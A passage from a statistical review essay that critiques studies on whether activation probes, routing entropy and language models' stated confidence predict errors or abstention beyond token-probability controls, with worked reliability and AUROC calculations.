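The coefficient on circuit loading was significant in all three languages, and de Varda and colleagues describe circuit loading and entropy as complementary. The LMG shares can't support that description, because they include variance that the other signals also explain. The significance tests are more informative. In Spanish the p-value was 0.002, which with about 2,000 problems corresponds to roughly half a percent of unique variance (somewhat more if the analysis left out many problems). About nine tenths of the 5.3 percent would then overlap with the other four signals. Entropy measures uncertainty imperfectly, and that error could easily produce the remaining half a percent. The English result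 is stronger, with a coefficient about four times as large.

They also report that circuit loading matched or exceeded both probes in every language. But LMG splits credit between similar signals, and these two probes read the same layer of the same model and were trained on the same labels. Each would probably have received a larger share without the other. Circuit loading does have the advantage of needing no labelled answers, however the variance is divided.

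A commonality analysis would have measured the overlap more directly. Grouping the five signals into circuit loading, probes and confidence measures would give only seven parts, including the variance that circuit loading shares with the confidence measures but not with the probes.

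## What have probe studies shown after controlling for output confidence?

Several groups have tested whether a model's activations help predict its errors after controlling for its output confidence. Carmichael's study is the most useful to examine closely because he reports how the result changes as he improves the control.

He measures the model's loss on each token, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. He regresses this loss on two control signals, the highest token probability and the length (norm) of the activation vector. He labels each token 1 if its loss was higher than the regression predicted and 0 if it was lower. For example, a token with a predicted loss of 2.0 and an actual loss of 3.1 is labeled 1. A linear probe learns to predict these labels from the activations at one layer, usually near the middle of the network.

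Carmichael evaluates the probe by converting every variable to ranks and calculating the partial correlation between probe score and loss, controlling for the same two signals.

These labels make the quality of the control unusually important. If the control signals captured all of the model's uncertainty, the labels would mostly depend on which token happened to come next, and a probe could predict them only by finding information the model hadn't used. If the control signals miss part of the uncertainty, that part stays in the labels and the probe learns to detect it. A probe that predicts the labels may therefore have found new information, or it may have found the same uncertainty that the control signals measured badly.

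### Results under better controls

The table gives the correlation between probe score and loss for three models, including Pythia 410M, one of a family of open models trained with the same recipe.

| Controls | GPT-2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.514 | 0.650 | 0.175 |
| Top-token probability | 0.289 | 0.236 | 0.092 |
| Top-token probability and norm | 0.289 | 0.240 | 0.107 |
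| Top-token probability, norm and output entropy | 0.211 | 0.103 | 0.035 |
| Top-token probability, norm and final-layer predictor | 0.140 | 0.137 | 0.043 |

The final-layer predictor is a small neural network that Carmichael trained to predict loss from the last layer's activations, from which the model computes its output probabilities. The bottom row comes from separate runs, in which the results with the two standard controls were slightly different. The model computes its output probabilities after the activations that the probe reads, but controlling for them is appropriate for testing the claim that those activations contain something the output doesn't reveal.

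On GPT-2, adding entropy as a control lowers the partial correlation from 0.289 to 0.211, so top-token probability had not removed all the information about the loss that the output contains. Suppose a model gives its top token a probability of 0.5. If the rest goes to one other token, the entropy is 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the rest is spread evenly over a thousand tokens, the entropy is 4.15 nats. When the model's probabilities are accurate, its expected loss equals the entropy, so the average loss should be much larger in the second case. A probe that detects this spread will seem to provide information beyond the output, even though the spread can be calculated from the output. Carmichael accepts that his probe partly detects the shape of the output distribution.

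The final-layer control leaves a partial correlation of 0.140, about half of what the two standard controls left. An imperfect control would produce this drop, since the false part of a partial correlation shrinks as the control gets closer to the construct it is meant to measure. But the true value could still be nonzero. If there were a real unique effect, the partial correlation would also fall at first, as the false part disappeared, and then level off. The GPT-2 results don't show where that would happen.

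The Qwen column is more worrying because the final-layer predictor leaves 0.137, compared with 0.103 for entropy. The last layer's activations determine entropy exactly, so a predictor that recovered all their information about loss should leave no more than entropy does. The final-layer predictor therefore probably misses some information about loss that entropy captures. The same is true, by a smaller margin, in Pythia 410M.

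Results from GPT-2 give a related reason for doubt. Carmichael also trained the usual probe at layer 11, the last or second-to-last of the network's 12 layers, and its partial correlation under the standard controls was 0.282, compared with 0.288 at the best layer. Activations close to the output therefore contain a signal of about the same strength, although it may not be the same signal. A harder test would control for the score of a final-layer probe trained on the same labels, because the existing predictor learned to predict the whole loss and may have used most of its capacity on the part that is easy to predict.

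The data support the claim that the probe predicts loss beyond the particular controls in each row. The abstract's statement that output-side readouts "cannot recover the residual" goes further, because it includes readouts that Carmichael didn't try.

### How good would the control have to be?

Carmichael's tables give raw and partial correlations but omit the correlations with the control signal, which the threshold reliability formula needs. They still set a minimum. For given raw and partial correlations, the product r_XZ r_YZ is smallest when the probe and the loss correlate equally with the control signal. In that case it equals (raw − partial) / (1 − partial), so

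threshold reliability ≥ (raw − partial) / [raw × (1 − partial)].

For GPT-2 with top-token probability as the only control, this is 0.225 / (0.514 × 0.711), or 0.62. The same formula works for several controls at once if the threshold is the share of the variance in real uncertainty that they capture together.

| Controls | GPT-2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-token probability | at least 0.62 | at least 0.83 | at least 0.52 |
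| Top-token probability, norm and entropy | at least 0.75 | at least 0.94 | at least 0.83 |

If top-token probability captures less than 62 percent of the variance in GPT-2's real uncertainty, imperfect control could account for the entire 0.289. The threshold may be higher. For example, it would be 70 percent if top-token uncertainty correlated at 0.8 with loss. These figures are approximate because they assume independent errors and treat rank correlations like ordinary ones.

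Token probabilities are almost perfectly repeatable, but they are an imperfect proxy for real uncertainty, so controlling for them can leave some of that uncertainty uncontrolled. In Qwen, even the fuller set of controls would have to capture at least 94 percent of the variance in real uncertainty before any of the remaining 0.103 could be a real effect, so I would not rely on that residual.

### Carmichael's replies

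Carmichael anticipated several of these objections. To check whether the relation between confidence and loss was too curved for his standard control, he trained a neural network to predict loss from top-token probability and norm, and controlled for its prediction. GPT-2's partial correlation was then 0.319, slightly higher than before. This is good evidence that a curved relation doesn't explain the remaining correlation. But the network used the same two inputs, so it couldn't recover the information about spread that entropy adds.

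He also varied the size of the final-layer predictor from 64 to 512 hidden units. The result on Qwen 2.5 7B was stable at every size, so the predictor wasn't too small. But the comparison with entropy suggests that something else about its training makes it a poor control.

Another check used ten probes trained on randomly shuffled labels. On GPT-2, their partial correlation averaged 0.014, against 0.292 for the real probe, so the procedure does not produce the correlation from random labels. However, shuffling also destroys the labels' relation to the model's uncertainty, so a probe that measured only leftover uncertainty would pass this test too.

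The Pythia results are the best evidence against the objection that leftover uncertainty automatically produces a large residual in every model. Three training runs with 24 layers and 16 attention heads had partial correlations of 0.100 to 0.106, while six other configurations had values from 0.208 to 0.382. In two of the three low runs, the partial correlation was close to zero after the final-layer control (0.003 and −0.012), so the method can return a result near zero.

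Carmichael's results on C4, a collection of web pages, are hard to explain on any account. A probe trained on Wikipedia text still worked on C4, yet probes trained on C4 itself had negative partial correlations in five of the seven models he tried. Carmichael suggests that C4 is messier and gives noisier labels. If the probes were only detecting leftover uncertainty, it isn't clear why those trained on web pages should fail.

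### Comparing models when control quality differs

Carmichael's main conclusion is that a model's architecture and training determine whether its activations contain a signal beyond confidence. Comparing models this way requires the control to work about equally well in each one.

A modest difference in control quality could produce the gap Carmichael reports. In the running example, a control that captures 70 percent of the variance in real uncertainty leaves a false partial correlation of 0.22, and one that captures 90 percent leaves 0.09. Carmichael calls Pythia configurations "healthy" at about 0.21 and above, and his collapsed runs are near 0.10.

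Carmichael's tables suggest that control quality differs between models. Adding entropy to the standard controls removes 27 percent of the residual in GPT-2, 57 percent in Qwen 2.5 7B and 67 percent in Pythia 410M. The gap between the GPT-2 and Pythia residuals barely changes, from 0.182 to 0.176, but the gap between Qwen and Pythia halves, from 0.133 to 0.068. Qwen's residual also falls below 0.15, which Carmichael treats as his detection floor. He set that floor for the standard controls, so Qwen doesn't formally fail his test, but he might have put it in a different group if he had included entropy from the start.

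The low raw correlation in Pythia 410M does not settle the matter. It is calculated without the control, but the probe was trained on labels that the control had shaped. A better control would leave less uncertainty in the labels, so the probe would learn less about uncertainty and even its raw correlation with loss would be lower.

Carmichael also followed two Pythia models through training. At the first checkpoint, both predicted text very poorly, with perplexities above 1,400, which is roughly as bad as choosing evenly among 1,400 tokens. Their partial correlations were already 0.315 and 0.297, higher than at the end of training. A crude model's output is a poor measure of its uncertainty, so the control may work badly at first and improve as the model does. This can't fully explain the pattern, because both partial correlations fell below 0.15 in the middle of training, and one then recovered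 to about 0.25 while that model's predictions continued to improve. The other rose to 0.214 and fell again. Repeating the analysis with entropy included at every checkpoint would show how much of this movement comes from the control.

The data so far support the claim that models differ in how much probe signal remains after one fixed set of controls, but they don't show that some models' activations contain more information beyond their outputs than others' do.

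### One error in eight

An operator might not care where the residual comes from if the probe catches errors that confidence misses. Carmichael tested whether it does by having the probe and confidence each flag the most suspicious 20 percent of cases, across nine combinations of three question-answering tasks and three models. In seven of the nine, the probe alone flagged between 10.9 and 13.4 percent of errors.

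The denominator here is all errors, including those detected using output confidence. Carmichael's abstract instead describes the result as one in eight of the errors not detected this way.

Flagging cases at random would also catch some errors that confidence misses. Carmichael calculated how many for GPT-2 on ordinary text, counting a token as an error if its loss was above the median. At a 20 percent flag rate, the missed errors that random flagging would catch make up 13.0 percent of all errors, and those the probe caught make up 14.9 percent. These figures imply that confidence missed 65 percent of all errors, so the probe caught about 23 percent of the missed errors, compared with 20 percent for random flagging. At a 10 percent flag rate, the probe's advantage was somewhat larger, 10.8 percent of all errors against 8.1 percent.

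Carmichael didn't calculate a random baseline for the question-answering tasks, but it's possible to put limits on one. Qwen got about 40 percent of the medical questions wrong. If confidence were useless, it would catch 20 percent of those errors, and random flagging would add another 16 percent of the errors. If everything confidence flagged were an error, it would catch half of them, and random flagging would add 10 percent. The probe added 13.4 percent, which is between these limits, so it could be better or worse than chance. Carmichael says the figures show that the probe catches errors confidence misses, but don't show that it does better than random flagging.

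On ordinary text, the probe alone caught 11.6 and 12.0 percent of errors in two Llama models with partial correlations near 0.09. That is nearly as much as the 14.5 percent in Mistral 7B, whose partial correlation was 0.313. An operator should therefore expect a probe with hardly any residual signal to catch about one in eight errors exclusively.

The operator could also flag more cases using confidence alone, which is simpler than adding a probe. Carmichael reports that confidence had higher precision than the probe at every flag rate he tested, meaning a larger share of its flags were real errors. A fair test would compare both signals combined against confidence alone at the same total number of flags.

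The probe did worst on fluent, confident, wrong answers to TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, which is where an operator would most want help. Its AUROC on these answers was between 0.499 and 0.568 in the three models. A probe that only gave a cleaner measure of uncertainty would fail in the same way. But the failure could also reflect the probe's training, since next-token prediction on Wikipedia may be poor preparation for detecting misconceptions.

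### A probe that loses to confidence

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers*, found the opposite and interpreted it just as cautiously. In the networks they studied, each layer sets how much it draws on each earlier layer. Routing entropy is high when a layer draws evenly on many earlier layers, which could plausibly be a sign of uncertainty.

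Researchers trained 24 small image classifiers, using three random seeds for each combination of two architectures, two datasets and two versions of the routing. For each classifier, they compared three predictors of whether its answer was right, all of which received the classifier's confidence. The first also received the routing entropy of every layer, the second received routing entropies shuffled between images, and the third received zeros instead. They scored the predictors on held-out images by log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a predictor gave to the actual outcome.

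Adding the real routing entropies to confidence made predictions worse than confidence alone by 0.0013 nats per image (95% interval 0.0005 to 0.0024). Adding shuffled entropies made them worse by about 0.0016 nats, because this meant fitting between 8 and 23 useless inputs. The real entropies reduced that loss by only a fifth, or 0.0003 nats (0.0001 to 0.0005).

The positive result from the shuffled comparison does not by itself show that routing contains information about errors beyond confidence, because shuffling breaks the relation between routing and confidence as well as the relation between routing and correctness. Real routing entropies are correlated with confidence, so they can help a predictor that has fitted the effect of confidence imperfectly, even if they would add nothing to one that had fitted it perfectly.

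It would also be a mistake to conclude that routing contains no extra information. Liang and colleagues give a formula for the gain from adding a signal:

observed gain = real information + excess loss of the confidence-only predictor − excess loss of the larger predictor.

Excess loss is how much worse a fitted predictor does than the best possible predictor with the same inputs. If routing contained 0.0020 nats of real information but the extra inputs added 0.0033 nats of excess loss, the observed gain would be −0.0013 nats, the value measured here.

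To find out how much information their predictor could miss, the researchers created artificial outcomes with a known effect. They paired each real confidence with the routing entropies of an image with similar confidence, then generated right and wrong answers so that routing added exactly 0.010 nats of information without changing the relation between confidence and accuracy. The predictor recovered between 24 and 59 percent of this gain across the four combinations of architecture and dataset. When routing added 0.005 nats, the predictor recovered 6 to 32 percent in three combinations and did worse than confidence alone in the fourth.

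For normally distributed variables, an effect of 0.010 nats corresponds to a partial correlation of about 0.14, the same as GPT-2's residual correlation under Carmichael's final-layer control. The comparison is rough because the two studies used very different networks, but it suggests that a null result from a flexible probe can be compatible with an effect that another study would report as a positive finding.

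Liang and colleagues also compared the accuracy of images with high and low routing entropy within narrow bands of confidence. Across 30 trained networks, including six from a third architecture, one test was clearly significant at the 0.05 level (p = 0.038). Networks with the same design as that one but different random seeds gave p-values of 0.477 and 0.699. Chance alone would produce about 1.5 significant results in 30 tests, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The null result is again weak evidence, because the corrected test had only a 19 to 85 percent chance of detecting an injected effect of 0.010 nats.

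The comparison with the full set of output scores was inconclusive. The predictor with routing did worse by 0.0009 nats on average, but the interval just included zero. A signal can add nothing to one set of controls and still add something to a larger set, as in suppression, so this comparison wasn't just a stricter version of the one with confidence.

They then tried a more conservative predictor, which kept a fitted model of the output fixed and learned only a correction to it. In artificial data with an effect of 0.010 nats, it recovered 8 percent of the gain in one setting and 23 percent in the other. The average was below the 25 percent minimum they had set in advance for continuing, so they never ran it on the real answers.

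Small choices in the code also affected the result. An earlier version of their analysis favoured routing by 0.0199 nats, with an interval that included zero. That version scaled the inputs using all the images and shuffled routing entropies between the training and test data. After they corrected these and some related choices, the result for the same 23 networks favoured confidence alone by 0.0013 nats.

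The study supports only the claim that this predictor does not improve on confidence in these small image classifiers. Threshold reliability doesn't apply because the study found no positive unique effect to explain.

### Gains over a weak baseline

A probe can also appear useful because the baseline is badly fitted, as the formula for observed gain shows. This may have happened in a study by Mishra and colleagues, who predicted whether an irrelevant detail in a physics problem would lower a model's confidence in the right answer. Their combined baseline used nine measurements that don't require activations, including entropy, the log-probability of the right answer and prompt length. Adding hidden states raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, a gain of 0.067. The 95 percent interval for the gain was −0.001 to 0.137, which just includes zero.

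But a classifier using only entropy, one of the nine measurements, scored 0.727, which was better than the baseline using all nine. The baseline probably fitted noise, because there were only 135 groups of problems. The strength of regularisation, a setting that limits such overfitting, varied from 0.01 to 100 between the five parts of the data, which also suggests an unstable fit. The combination with hidden states scored only 0.045 higher than entropy alone. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10 percent of the stable groups, it also missed more of the sensitive ones (71 percent, against 64 percent for entropy).

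Mishra and colleagues also checked whether their probe merely detected hard problems. They trained another probe to predict whether the model would answer correctly, and removed its influence from the first probe's score. The first probe's AUROC for predicting sensitivity fell only from 0.760 to 0.738. But the correctness probe predicted sensitivity with an AUROC of 0.766, slightly better than the probe trained for that purpose. The two probes may measure different things, or both may be imperfect measures of difficulty. Combining their scores would help distinguish these possibilities. If the scores were normally distributed and unrelated apart from their link to sensitivity, the combination should have an AUROC of about 0.84, whereas combining two measures of difficulty would raise the AUROC less.

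The study supports the claim that hidden states predict this kind of sensitivity about as well as entropy does, but it can't yet show that they add anything beyond entropy. AUROCs alone aren't enough to calculate a threshold reliability, because it also depends on how closely the probe's score follows the control signal. Mishra and colleagues recommend comparing any new probe with a fitted uncertainty baseline on the same cases, and warn against relying on easier comparisons such as random directions.

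Results for code models are similar. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) ranked several attempts at the same programming problem by how likely they were to pass its tests, so differences in difficulty between problems could not help the probe. In DiffuCoder, which writes code by repeatedly revising a partly hidden draft, the probe scored 0.842 and output entropy scored 0.838. In Qwen2.5-Coder, the probe scored 0.677 and the log-probability of the code scored 0.703. The DiffuCoder comparison used only 19 problems, and the paper claims neither a significant difference nor equivalence. These scores are for each signal alone, so they don't show whether combining the signals would help.

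### Detecting a mistake without predicting its effect

Goel and colleagues showed that their probe detects corrupted steps in arithmetic. They needed no statistical control because they inserted the errors themselves and compared clean and corrupted versions of the same problem, so the problem's difficulty can't explain the result. The probe scored above 0.98, while the best output signal in each model scored between 0.574 and 0.694. When they trained the probe on four types of error and tested it on the fifth, it still scored above 0.91 every time.

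This is strong evidence that a corrupted step is much easier to detect from the activations than from the output signals tested. However, one of those signals, the highest entropy in the answer, may not have been working. Its AUROC was exactly 0.500 in the two Llama models with detailed results, which is what a signal with the same value for every answer would produce.

The probe's AUROC for predicting wrong answers was between 0.47 and 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, so the study does not show that the probe predicts them beyond confidence. But there may have been only a handful of failures to predict. Goel and colleagues counted a failure only if the model answered the clean version of a problem correctly and the corrupted version wrongly. The models solved less than a third of the clean problems, and corruption typically lowered their accuracy by only 4 to 8 percentage points. The reported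 percentages are consistent with 86 problems in each condition. With six failures among 86 problems, an AUROC near 0.5 would have a standard error of about 0.12, so a moderately useful probe could easily look useless.

An experiment on the models gives separate evidence that detecting the corruption is different from predicting its effect. When the probe detected a corrupted step, Goel and colleagues had the model redo that step and continue from the new result. The probe then flagged corruption in 32 to 39 percent of cases, down from nearly all, but accuracy did not improve to match. Most of these models got most of the clean problems wrong, so removing the inserted mistake often left other mistakes that the model had made itself.

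## What has been shown by separating a model's stated confidence from its token probabilities?

Most operators can't train a probe because they can't access a model's activations, but they can ask the model how confident it is. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that this stated confidence is a better guide to whether the model will stand by its answer than to whether the answer is right. Part of his argument relies on controlling for token probability.

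In his task, a model first answers a question. In a separate call, it sees the question and its own answer, and rates how likely the answer is to be correct on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Later it sees its answer again and either abstains or commits to the answer, which supposedly sends it to a user. The model isn't told about abstaining when it gives the rating, and it doesn't see the rating when it decides.

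Kumaran ran the task on four models that answered without reasoning first (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B). Each answered factual questions with four options and science questions with ten, for eight combinations of model and dataset. Abstention rates ranged from 6 to 83 percent. The models abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, but only by 3 to 22 percentage points.

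The control signal is the probability the model gave to the option it chose, after temperature scaling, which divides the log-probabilities of all the options by a constant and converts the results back to probabilities. Kumaran used separate questions to choose the constant that made the probabilities match the model's accuracy as closely as possible. The constant was between 3.4 and 7.8, so the original probabilities were much too extreme.

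This adjustment affects how well the control works. A companion study, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, March 2026), compared how well scaled and unscaled probabilities predicted abstention in GPT-4o. With the same additional predictors, the pseudo-R² was 0.153 for scaled probabilities and 0.063 for unscaled ones. Both sets of probabilities come from the same output, so a different scaling constant could change how much a linear control removes. Scaling the probabilities to match accuracy also doesn't guarantee that they match the model's own confidence.

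### What remained after the control

In the typical combination, the token measure had an AUROC of 0.72 for correctness and 0.73 for abstention. The verbal rating did as well on abstention (0.73) but much worse on correctness (0.60).

Kumaran used the commonality formulas with McFadden's pseudo-R² to divide the explained variance among the token measure, the ten-step rating and a second rating from 0 to 100. For abstention, a median of 45 percent of the explained variance was shared. The stronger of the two ratings uniquely accounted for a median of 34 percent, and the token measure for 11 percent. For correctness, the token measure uniquely accounted for between 42 and 87 percent, while the ratings added very little.

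He attributes the shared part for abstention to both kinds of signal partly tracking the truth. But his figure pools every overlap among the three signals, including variance that the two verbal ratings share only with each other, so it doesn't show how much the ratings have in common with token probability.

He then residualized the ten-step rating on the token measure. The residual still predicted abstention in all eight combinations, with a median AUROC of 0.64 (range 0.54 to 0.77). Its median AUROC for predicting correctness was 0.49 (range 0.40 to 0.58), about chance. Kumaran concludes that the rating contains a component that is tied to the model's later commitment but independent of whether its answer is correct.

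Token probabilities explained only 2 to 16 percent of the variance in the stated confidence rating, so the residual after controlling for them still correlated at 0.92 or more with the original rating. Low correlations between the two measures are common. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found an average correlation of only 0.135 between stated and token-based confidence across tasks and 30 models. The paper describes stated confidence as a "lossy channel" for internal confidence, which is a different explanation from stated confidence carrying a separate commitment signal.

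### Two noisy readings of one confidence

Suppose a model has a single inner confidence C, and that the verbal rating V, the token measure Z and the tendency to commit D all depend on it:

V = √v C + e_V

Z = √a C + e_Z

D = d C + e_D

Every variable has a variance of 1 and the errors are independent. The model abstains when D is below some threshold. There is no separate commitment signal. After residualizing V on Z, the correlation between the residual and D is

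d √v (1 − a) / √(1 − va).

This is the false effect derived earlier: the verbal residual predicts abstention whenever the token measure is imperfect.

Kumaran's figures show how large the effect could be. For normally distributed variables and an outcome that divides the cases evenly, a correlation ρ corresponds to an AUROC of

1/2 + (2/π) arcsin(ρ/√2).

An AUROC of 0.73 then corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. The verbal rating and the token measure typically correlate at about 0.33. These three correlations give v = a = 1/3 and d = 0.87. The residual should then correlate at 0.35 with the tendency to commit, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.66. This is close to the 0.64 that Kumaran found.

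This match is no evidence for the single-construct model, because any account with the same three correlations gives the same residual. It does mean that the abstention result can't rule the model out. The threshold reliability is typically about one third, but it varies widely between combinations, from roughly 0.09 for Gemma 4 to 0.60 for GPT-4o on the same factual questions. (The conversion is rough where abstention is very common or very rare.)

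The March study gives some idea of how well token probability measures a model's confidence. Kumaran and colleagues asked the same questions with and without a fifth option for abstaining, and compared the model's highest confidence in any of the four real options between the two versions. In Gemma 3, the two values correlated at 0.58 on questions it answered and 0.40 on questions where it abstained. In Qwen 80B, the correlations were 0.78 and 0.61. Splitting the questions this way can lower the correlations, and the extra option may change the confidence itself, so these aren't clean estimates of reliability. But they make it hard to treat token probability as a nearly perfect measure of confidence.

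### What a noisy readout predicts

Kumaran considers a rival to his own account, in which the verbal rating is a true signal about correctness plus noise, and the model abstains when the rating falls below a threshold. He recognises that the rating would also predict abstention better than correctness under this account, because it directly determines the decision. But he says that removing the true signal would leave only noise, which should predict neither abstention nor correctness.

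This is wrong for the account as he describes it. If abstention depends on the rating, it also depends on the noise in the rating, because noise that lowers an answer's rating makes it more likely to fall below the threshold. Suppose noise makes up half the variance in the rating and the model abstains on half the questions. Even with a perfect control for the true signal, the leftover noise would predict abstention with an AUROC of 0.83 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.5.

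Kumaran attributes that pattern to his preferred account, in which the rating is the true signal plus an independent commitment component. The two accounts have the same equation, in which the true signal plus a term unrelated to correctness is compared with a threshold. They differ only in whether that term is called noise or commitment.

His prediction would hold if the noise arose only while the model produced the rating, and the later decision depended on the true signal alone. This is plausible because the model makes the decision in a separate call without seeing the rating. But the prediction then requires controlling perfectly for the true signal, and the single-construct problem returns if the control is imperfect.

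Both accounts also imply that the rating predicts abstention perfectly. But its AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.80, so under either account, some other source of variation must also affect the decision.

### The evidence from correctness

Kumaran has a better argument against the single-construct model. If the verbal residual contained leftover confidence, and confidence tracks the truth, the residual should also predict correctness in the same direction, but it doesn't. The table below compares his median AUROCs with those from the single-construct model, calculated with the values of v, a and d from above and a relation between confidence and correctness set to match the token measure.

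| Signal and outcome | Observed | Single-construct model |
|---|---|---|
| Token measure, abstention | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Verbal rating, abstention | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Verbal residual, abstention | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Token measure, correctness | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Verbal rating, correctness | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Verbal residual, correctness | 0.49 | 0.65 |

The raw scores are enough to show that the single-construct model, which treats stated confidence and token probabilities as two noisy measures of one confidence, fails on correctness. The two measures predict abstention equally well, so under this model they should also predict correctness equally well, but token probabilities predict it much better. The single-construct model also implies that abstention should be about 51 percentage points more common after wrong answers than after right ones, but the largest difference Kumaran found was 22 points.

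He also makes a less secure claim. In several combinations, the residual's AUROC for correctness was below 0.5, meaning that answers with a higher residual were less likely to be right. He calls this an "active reversal" and treats it as evidence against a leftover truth signal. But the ratings come in only ten steps, so many answers share a rating. Among those answers, the residual is a constant minus a multiple of the token measure, so it ranks them in exactly the reverse order of token confidence. AUROC depends only on ranks, so this reversal has its full effect on the AUROC however small the multiple is.

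This is clearest in an extreme case, the science questions, where Gemma 4 gave 292 of its 296 valid numeric ratings as 100. The token measure's AUROCs were 0.79 for correctness and 0.82 for abstention, while the residual's were 0.215 and 0.177, almost exactly one minus those values. Kumaran sets this case aside as degenerate, but the same thing happens to a lesser degree wherever ratings are tied. A rough calculation from his raw AUROCs and correlations avoids the problem and gives the residual an AUROC for correctness between 0.50 and 0.59, with a median of 0.53. The reversal is therefore probably an artefact, though 0.53 is still far below the 0.65 that the single-construct model requires.

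A small change to the model fits much better. In this version, a single inner confidence still drives both the rating and abstention, but it correlates only weakly with correctness (0.28). Token probability measures this confidence and also contains some evidence about the answer that the confidence does not reflect. The abstention figures stay the same. The verbal rating's AUROC for correctness becomes 0.57, the AUROC of its residual becomes 0.50, and abstention is about 15 points more common after wrong answers.

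Kumaran's main comparison therefore holds. Stated confidence predicts these models' later decisions better than it predicts whether they are right, and token probability contains information about correctness that the ratings lack. The first result also held when he removed a warning from the abstention prompt, although GPT-4o's abstention rate on factual questions fell from 72 to 35 percent. These results don't establish his explanation that the rating measures readiness to commit "rather than a noisy estimate of correctness", because an inaccurate sense of confidence would produce similar figures. He nearly accepts this when he says he isn't claiming that stated confidence is "not confidence".

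The rating and the abstention decision may also share errors. Both come from similar prompts that show the model its previous answer, whereas the token measure comes from the original question. A quirk in how the model reacts to seeing its own answers could affect the rating and the decision but not the token measure.

### The reverse control

Kumaran also residualized the token measure on the verbal rating, and the residual had median AUROCs of 0.69 for correctness and 0.63 for abstention. He takes this to mean that token probability is evidence about the answer, and that it predicts abstention because it tracks whether the answer is correct.

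Two imperfect measures of the same confidence would give the same abstention result. The verbal residual did not predict abstention reliably better than the token residual (p = 0.23). As Kumaran notes, the two residuals differ most clearly in how well they predict correctness, which is a finding about the extra information in token probability.

### A weaker control in reasoning models

Four reasoning models showed a similar gap, with the verbal rating predicting abstention better than correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of model and dataset (median difference 0.16). These comparisons are direct, so they don't depend on the quality of any statistical control.

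A reasoning model has often settled on an answer before it writes the final token, so the probability of that token is nearly 1 even if the model expressed doubts earlier in its reasoning. For two of the datasets, Kumaran therefore cut the reasoning off at 95 percent of its length and asked for the current answer. For the hardest multiple-choice questions, he used the end of the reasoning instead. A suitable token measure was available in only seven combinations, and in four of them the verbal rating predicted correctness better than the token measure did.

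After controlling for the token-probability measure and for whether the answer was right, the verbal rating kept a median of 87 percent of its predictive power for abstention (measured as AUROC above 0.5). This is weak evidence about the rating, because controlling for a measure that captures almost nothing removes little of the rating's predictive power. For Qwen on the hardest multiple-choice questions, the token measure's AUROC for abstention was 0.52, and the rating kept 98 percent of its power. For Gemini 3 Flash on the factual questions, where the token measure was better, the rating kept only 36 percent. The pattern isn't perfect, since Gemini's token measure was also fairly good on the science questions, where the rating kept 78 percent. Kumaran fairly describes the token measure in reasoning models as only a partial reference.

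### Steering abstention in Gemma 4

Kumaran also altered Gemma 4's activations. He first trained probes on the activations just after the model's answer, before it saw the abstention prompt. One probe predicted whether the model would later abstain, with an AUROC of 0.94, and another predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.66. The activations at that point predicted the model's later decision much better than its stated confidence did.

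To test for a causal effect, he subtracted the average activations of 100 answers with low verbal ratings from those of 100 answers with high ratings. This gave a direction in activation space associated with stated confidence. He constructed a token-probability direction in the same way, and removed the part of the stated-confidence direction that lay along it. On 200 other questions, he then added the remainder to the activations while the model was deciding whether to abstain. Pushing towards low confidence increased abstention. Pushing towards high confidence had a smaller effect, possibly because Gemma 4 rarely abstained to begin with.

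The steering result is stronger evidence than a correlation that something in this direction affects abstention. It is less convincing as evidence that the effect is specific to verbal confidence, because removing one direction from another has the same flaw as residualizing. The two original directions had a cosine similarity of 0.35 to 0.48, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Suppose both are imperfect estimates of one confidence direction, with independent errors and a similarity of 0.42. The original verbal direction then has a similarity of 0.65 with the true direction, and the remainder, which is what is left of the verbal direction after the other is removed, still has a similarity of 0.41. Steering with the remainder could therefore work by changing the model's general confidence.

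The token-probability direction also changed abstention after the matching removal. In Gemma 3, the two directions had a similarity of about 0.80 where abstention was easiest to predict, so Kumaran didn't attempt the separation because too little would have been left to interpret. The similarity suggests that Gemma 3 represents stated and token confidence in much the same way, even though the scores correlate at only about 0.4.

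### The same test on activations

The March study made a similar argument about two kinds of confidence. Verbal ratings improved the prediction of abstention beyond token probability alone in all four models tested, and token probability improved it beyond the ratings alone. Kumaran and colleagues interpret this as evidence of a partly independent evaluative signal, but their argument for separable constructs has the weakness described earlier.

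They also trained linear probes on Gemma 3's activations just before it answered. The probes explained 39 percent of the variance in the verbal ratings and 58 percent of the variance in token confidence. Adding the activations to token confidence as a predictor of the verbal ratings increased R-squared by 0.27, and adding them to the verbal ratings as a predictor of token confidence increased it by 0.45. Adding either confidence measure to the activations increased R-squared by no more than 0.003. They conclude that both measures are incomplete readings of a richer internal state, and describe the two predictions as "largely independent".

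Suppose instead that the activations contain a single confidence, which explains v = 0.39 of the variance in the ratings and a = 0.58 of the variance in token confidence. Once the activations are known, neither measure helps to predict the other. The token measure alone explains va of the variance in the ratings, so adding activations increases the R-squared by

v − va = 0.39 × (1 − 0.58) = 0.16.

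The increase in the other direction is 0.58 × (1 − 0.39) = 0.35. A single confidence would therefore account for about 60 percent of the first reported increase and almost 80 percent of the second.

A single construct can't account for all of the results. It would produce a correlation of √(0.39 × 0.58), or 0.48, between the two measures, but the observed correlation was 0.37. Dividing 0.37 by 0.48 gives an estimate of 0.78 for the correlation between the parts of the two measures that the activations predict. This estimate treats the unpredicted parts as unrelated, which fits the finding that neither measure adds much to the activations. A single construct would require a correlation of 1, but 0.78 is still much too high for the predicted parts to be largely independent.

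The correlation between a probe for token confidence and a probe for verbal ratings can be below 1 even if the model has only one kind of confidence. The model's activations also help determine features of its output that have little to do with confidence, such as a preference for the first option in a list. A probe that predicts token confidence can use these features, which would lower the correlation.

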